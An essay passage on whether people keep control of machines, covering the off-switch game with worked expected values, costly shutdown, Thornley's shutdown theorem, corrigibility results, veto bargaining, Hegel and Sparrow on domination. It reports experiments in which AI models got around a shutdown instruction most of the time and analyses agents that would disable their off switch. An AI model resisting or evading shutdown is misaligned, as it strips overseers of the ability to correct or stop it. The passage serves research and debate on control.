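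Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. Their example is a heating system that could keep a room warm in a blizzard, but that somebody has set never to run at full power. They call its full capacity "intrinsic variety" and the part it will use "effective variety", and only effective variety counts towards control. An off switch that nobody would dare to use adds only intrinsic variety. The switch in Kaczynski's passage still works, so this distinction describes his worry more exactly than he did.

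But control does not require directing every detail. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without deciding each sheep's path, and the delivery company lets its drivers decide how to drive. Too much control at one level can reduce control at another, as when a manager dictates every step to researchers and gets worse research. So people might still be in control when machines make decisions that people could not make themselves, as long as people can tell whether the results are good and change course if they are not.

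One weakness of the account is that whoever sets a goal also decides what counts as attaining it. By that standard, people who have learned to want only what their machines provide would seem to have excellent control. Chin and colleagues partly allow for this by counting it as a failure when someone replaces productive goals with unproductive ones. But when people in a city stop asking for a tram, outsiders often find it hard to tell whether they have changed their minds or given up.

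### The off-switch game

An off switch is useful only if the machine doesn't disable it. A machine given a job may have a reason to disable its switch even if it doesn't fear death, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when this reason disappears.

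The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action, and it can act at once and bypass the switch, tell the human its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot's action would be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Only the human can tell which value is correct.

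- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once because the human's choice gives the robot information it lacks, so the robot keeps its switch. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, it would expect 9.8 from acting and 9.9 from waiting, so it would still wait, but would gain only 0.1. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting.

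This result depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They model people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For a simpler calculation, suppose the human makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only if the human is wrong less than 40% of the time. For the robot that is 99% sure, the limit falls to 1%. A very confident machine that is trying to serve people's interests would therefore overrule almost anyone.

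*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot that is too uncertain will defer so often that it is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that even when people reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain.

### A price on shutdown

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of shutdown at zero, and in their game the human loses nothing by using the switch. The next table adds such a loss, which is an extension of their game and not one of their results. It represents whatever people lose when a machine they rely on stops.

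| Cost of shutdown | What the human does about a bad action | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops it | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| 4 | Stops it | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 |
| 8 | Stops it | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 |
| 12 | Lets it happen, because losing 10 is better than losing 12 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |

If using the switch loses people 8, having it adds only 0.8 to the 2 they would get without one. If the loss is above 10, the switch adds nothing because it no longer makes sense to use it, even though it works just as well and people can still tell good actions from bad ones.

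The robot also has no reason to accept a loss of 12 to disable the switch, since it can predict that nobody will press it. If a machine leaves its off switch alone, its designers may have done their work well, or people may have come to depend on the machine so much that they won't turn it off. Testing whether the machine resists shutdown would not distinguish these two cases.

### What if the machine has other goals?

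In the off-switch game, the robot has the same goal as the human, but much of the later work on shutdown does not assume this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the aim of this work as an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor triggers its own shutdown, and that otherwise pursues its objectives well.

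*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that shows why it is difficult to keep an agent from interfering with its off button. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 0. There is a 30% chance that somebody will press the button if the agent does nothing, and a 10% chance if it interferes. Its expected value is 7 if it does nothing and 9 if it interferes, so it interferes. If it preferred being off, it would press the button itself or try to get someone else to. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent leaves the button alone only if it doesn't care whether it is on or off.

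One of those assumptions is that the agent does not mind interfering in itself. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog would rather eat it, but not once he has told it to stop. An agent with preferences like these could want to keep going and still accept a request to shut down.

A willingness to accept correction may be hard to build into a single score for an agent to maximise. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward of the usual kind can satisfy all five standard conditions for accepting correction across a broad class of environments. This is a reason to keep an agent's safety goals separate from its main task.

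Tests of whether AI models allow themselves to be shut down have had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. With instructions to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models complied every time if the instructions explained exactly how to do so.

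Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of this resistance, and that the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would resist in order to continue with something catastrophic. He also argues that proposed technical solutions make models noticeably less useful, so developers should find out how serious the problem is before accepting that loss. The incidents of 2026, in which agents pursued their tasks recklessly, are some reason to accept at least part of it. But switching a machine off can be too expensive even if it never resists.

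### The power to refuse

In 1978, the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal published a model of people whose only power is to say no. In a typical example, a school board that wants to spend as much as it can proposes a budget, which voters can accept or reject but not change. If they reject it, the district gets a fallback budget fixed in advance.

Suppose the typical voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the proposal fails, spending falls back to $8 million, $2 million less than this voter wants. The board can therefore ask for just under $12 million and win.

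| Fallback budget | Most the board can get |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million |
| $8 million | $12 million |
| $5 million | $15 million |
| Nothing, so the schools close | $20 million |

The board can spend more when a rejection would leave the district with less. If rejecting the budget would mean no schools at all, voters will accept twice the budget they want.

A city is in the voters' position if its only power over an automated system is to stop it. Suppose it hires a company whose AI runs the water supply. In the first year the city still has its old engineers and control room, so it can take the work back, and the company can't charge much more than it would cost the city to do so. Ten years later the engineers have retired. The city still has the same right to cancel, but the company can now charge almost as much as the city would lose by going without water.

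A poor fallback matters even if nobody is trying to exploit it. If rejecting a budget leaves $5 million, voters would rather accept any budget between $5 million and $15 million, whether a greedy board proposed it or it came about by accident. If rejecting it leaves nothing, the range widens to between zero and $20 million. In the same way, the worse off people would be without a system, the further it can drift from what they want before it makes sense to stop it, even if it has no goals of its own. System autonomy can therefore increase as people become more dependent on the machines, even if the machines never change.

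The board has an advantage because only it can make a proposal. If voters could amend the budget, they would settle on $10 million whatever the fallback was. People who can change an automated system's instructions are in the same position as voters who can amend the budget, so control over the system's goals matters more than an off switch.

A veto can also bring real concessions when the proposer has a lot to lose from a refusal and the other side can wait. During the suspension of June 2026, the US government needed Fable 5 much less than Anthropic needed to sell it, and the company offered stronger safeguards and earlier access to future models.

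### Hegel's master and servant

Hegel described a different way for power to undermine itself in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people each want the other to recognise them as independent. They fight, and one gives in to save his life and becomes the other's servant. The master now has someone to admire him, but gets little satisfaction from it, because he does not regard the servant as an equal. He also relies on the servant for everything he uses. The servant, meanwhile, gains skill and confidence by working on the world. (English writers often say "master and slave", but Hegel's word *Knecht* is closer to "servant".)

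In *The tragedy of the master* (2015), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh responds to warnings that robots will enslave people by arguing that the main problem may be that people remain masters. They become vulnerable because they depend on the machines, and alienated because they no longer work on the world themselves. Their own lives may also become automated. In his view, repairing a machine counts as working on the world because it takes practical knowledge, but supervising one does not. By this standard, a mechanic is less alienated than an executive with the authority to shut down the whole factory.

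Coeckelbergh also questions the comparison. He thinks that talk of masters and slaves makes doubtful assumptions about how people relate to technology, though it does draw attention to power and unemployment among people. The comparison is weakest for the servant, because no machine is known to want recognition and none became a servant by giving up a fight to save its life. Hegel's point that the master depends on the servant requires neither, so it applies better to machines.

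Wiener used real slavery to make a similar point. Slave owners wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and he thought nobody could be completely both. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a duller Roman and in practice ran the Roman's affairs. The Roman could have sold the philosopher or had him beaten at any time, but he had rather little control over his own household.

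Hegel's objection to being a master is that it defeats its own purpose. *What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025) replies that the main objection is that a master dominates a slave. The Greek philosopher was still a slave even if he made every decision in his master's house.

### Would a kind machine be a master?

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) considers the opposite arrangement, with people in the weaker position. Many researchers hope to make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at nearly everything, that cares about human welfare. Sparrow argues that people would not be free even if those researchers succeeded.

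He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take the weaker one's interests into account. The stronger party dominates even if it never interferes. A dog with a kind owner may be free to go anywhere in the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it. Butler's well-treated domesticated humans would be in the same situation.

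A defender of friendly AI could answer that such an AI would ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow grants that this would be better, but compares it to a benevolent dictatorship. Democratic governments also have power over their citizens, but citizens can challenge a government's decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. The people who worry most about superintelligence think it could defeat any such attempt.

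For Sparrow's purposes, an off switch can be valuable even if people can't use it to steer the AI. If people could stop an AI without unbearable consequences, it would have to take their interests into account, and so would dominate them less. If using the switch did more harm than it prevented, it would give them little protection, just as citizens would have little protection from a bad government if they could remove it only by burning down the capital.

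Sparrow's standard may be too strict. Denmark's army could presumably overthrow its government, but few people would say it dominates the Danes. Law, divided command and soldiers who would refuse such an order make a coup difficult, and Pettit's definition of domination allows for degrees. People might build similar checks into AI, for instance by having systems from several developers monitor one another. But it is hard to know whether such checks would hold against an AI much more intelligent than the people who designed the checks.

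Pettit's account also requires someone who dominates. A road network cannot dominate people, even if it leaves them few choices, because it has no will to impose. For now, the companies and governments that own AI are better candidates for that role, since they can decide who may use it and on what terms.

### Pauses, threats and substitutes

Stopping a machine need not be all or nothing. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The first of these halts happened on four days in March 2020, and each time trading resumed after a quarter of an hour. The rule partly answers Wiener, because no person has to react at the speed of a trading program. It is also cheap. If a partial shutdown in the off-switch game costs 2 and still prevents the bad action, waiting is worth 0.6 ×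 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, nearly as much as with a free switch. (Economists disagree about whether these halts calm traders or make them sell sooner, to get out before trading stops.)

The threat of a shutdown can work without being carried out. If people would lose 8 by shutting the machine down, the threat is believable, because stopping a bad action is still better than letting it happen. If they would lose 12, it is not believable unless they have committed themselves in advance, perhaps with a law that automatically requires a shutdown. People get the full 6 if this commitment leads the operator to avoid every bad action, but they lose 12 when it fails. The commitment is better than having no switch if it prevents more than one in six bad actions.

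Threats work only on agents that can anticipate them, such as companies, governments and perhaps some AI agents, so they cannot deter a road network. Threatening an AI agent directly is also risky, because an agent like Thornley's, which prefers to stay on, would have a reason to attack the switch. It is probably safer to threaten the company that runs the agent, because its managers can understand the law with the help of lawyers.

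People can more easily switch a machine off, or threaten to, when they have a good substitute for it. In March 2019 criminals locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay. Its workers kept many plants going by hand, using printed orders and the help of colleagues who remembered older methods. The attack still cost Hydro about $70 million, but with a worse fallback it might have had to pay whatever the criminals asked.

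A substitute can be worth paying for even if it is seldom needed. If it lowers the cost of shutdown in the game from 12 to 3, the expected value rises from 2 to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, so people should be willing to spend up to 2.8 to keep it ready. But this costs money every year and may never bring a benefit, so a firm under pressure from competitors will be tempted to get rid of its old equipment and let its staff forget how to use it.

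Airline pilots can switch off the autopilot whenever they like, and this usually gives them control because they can fly the plane themselves. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and its autopilot disconnected. The plane could still fly, but the confused crew pulled its nose up until it stalled, and all 228 people on board died. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights.
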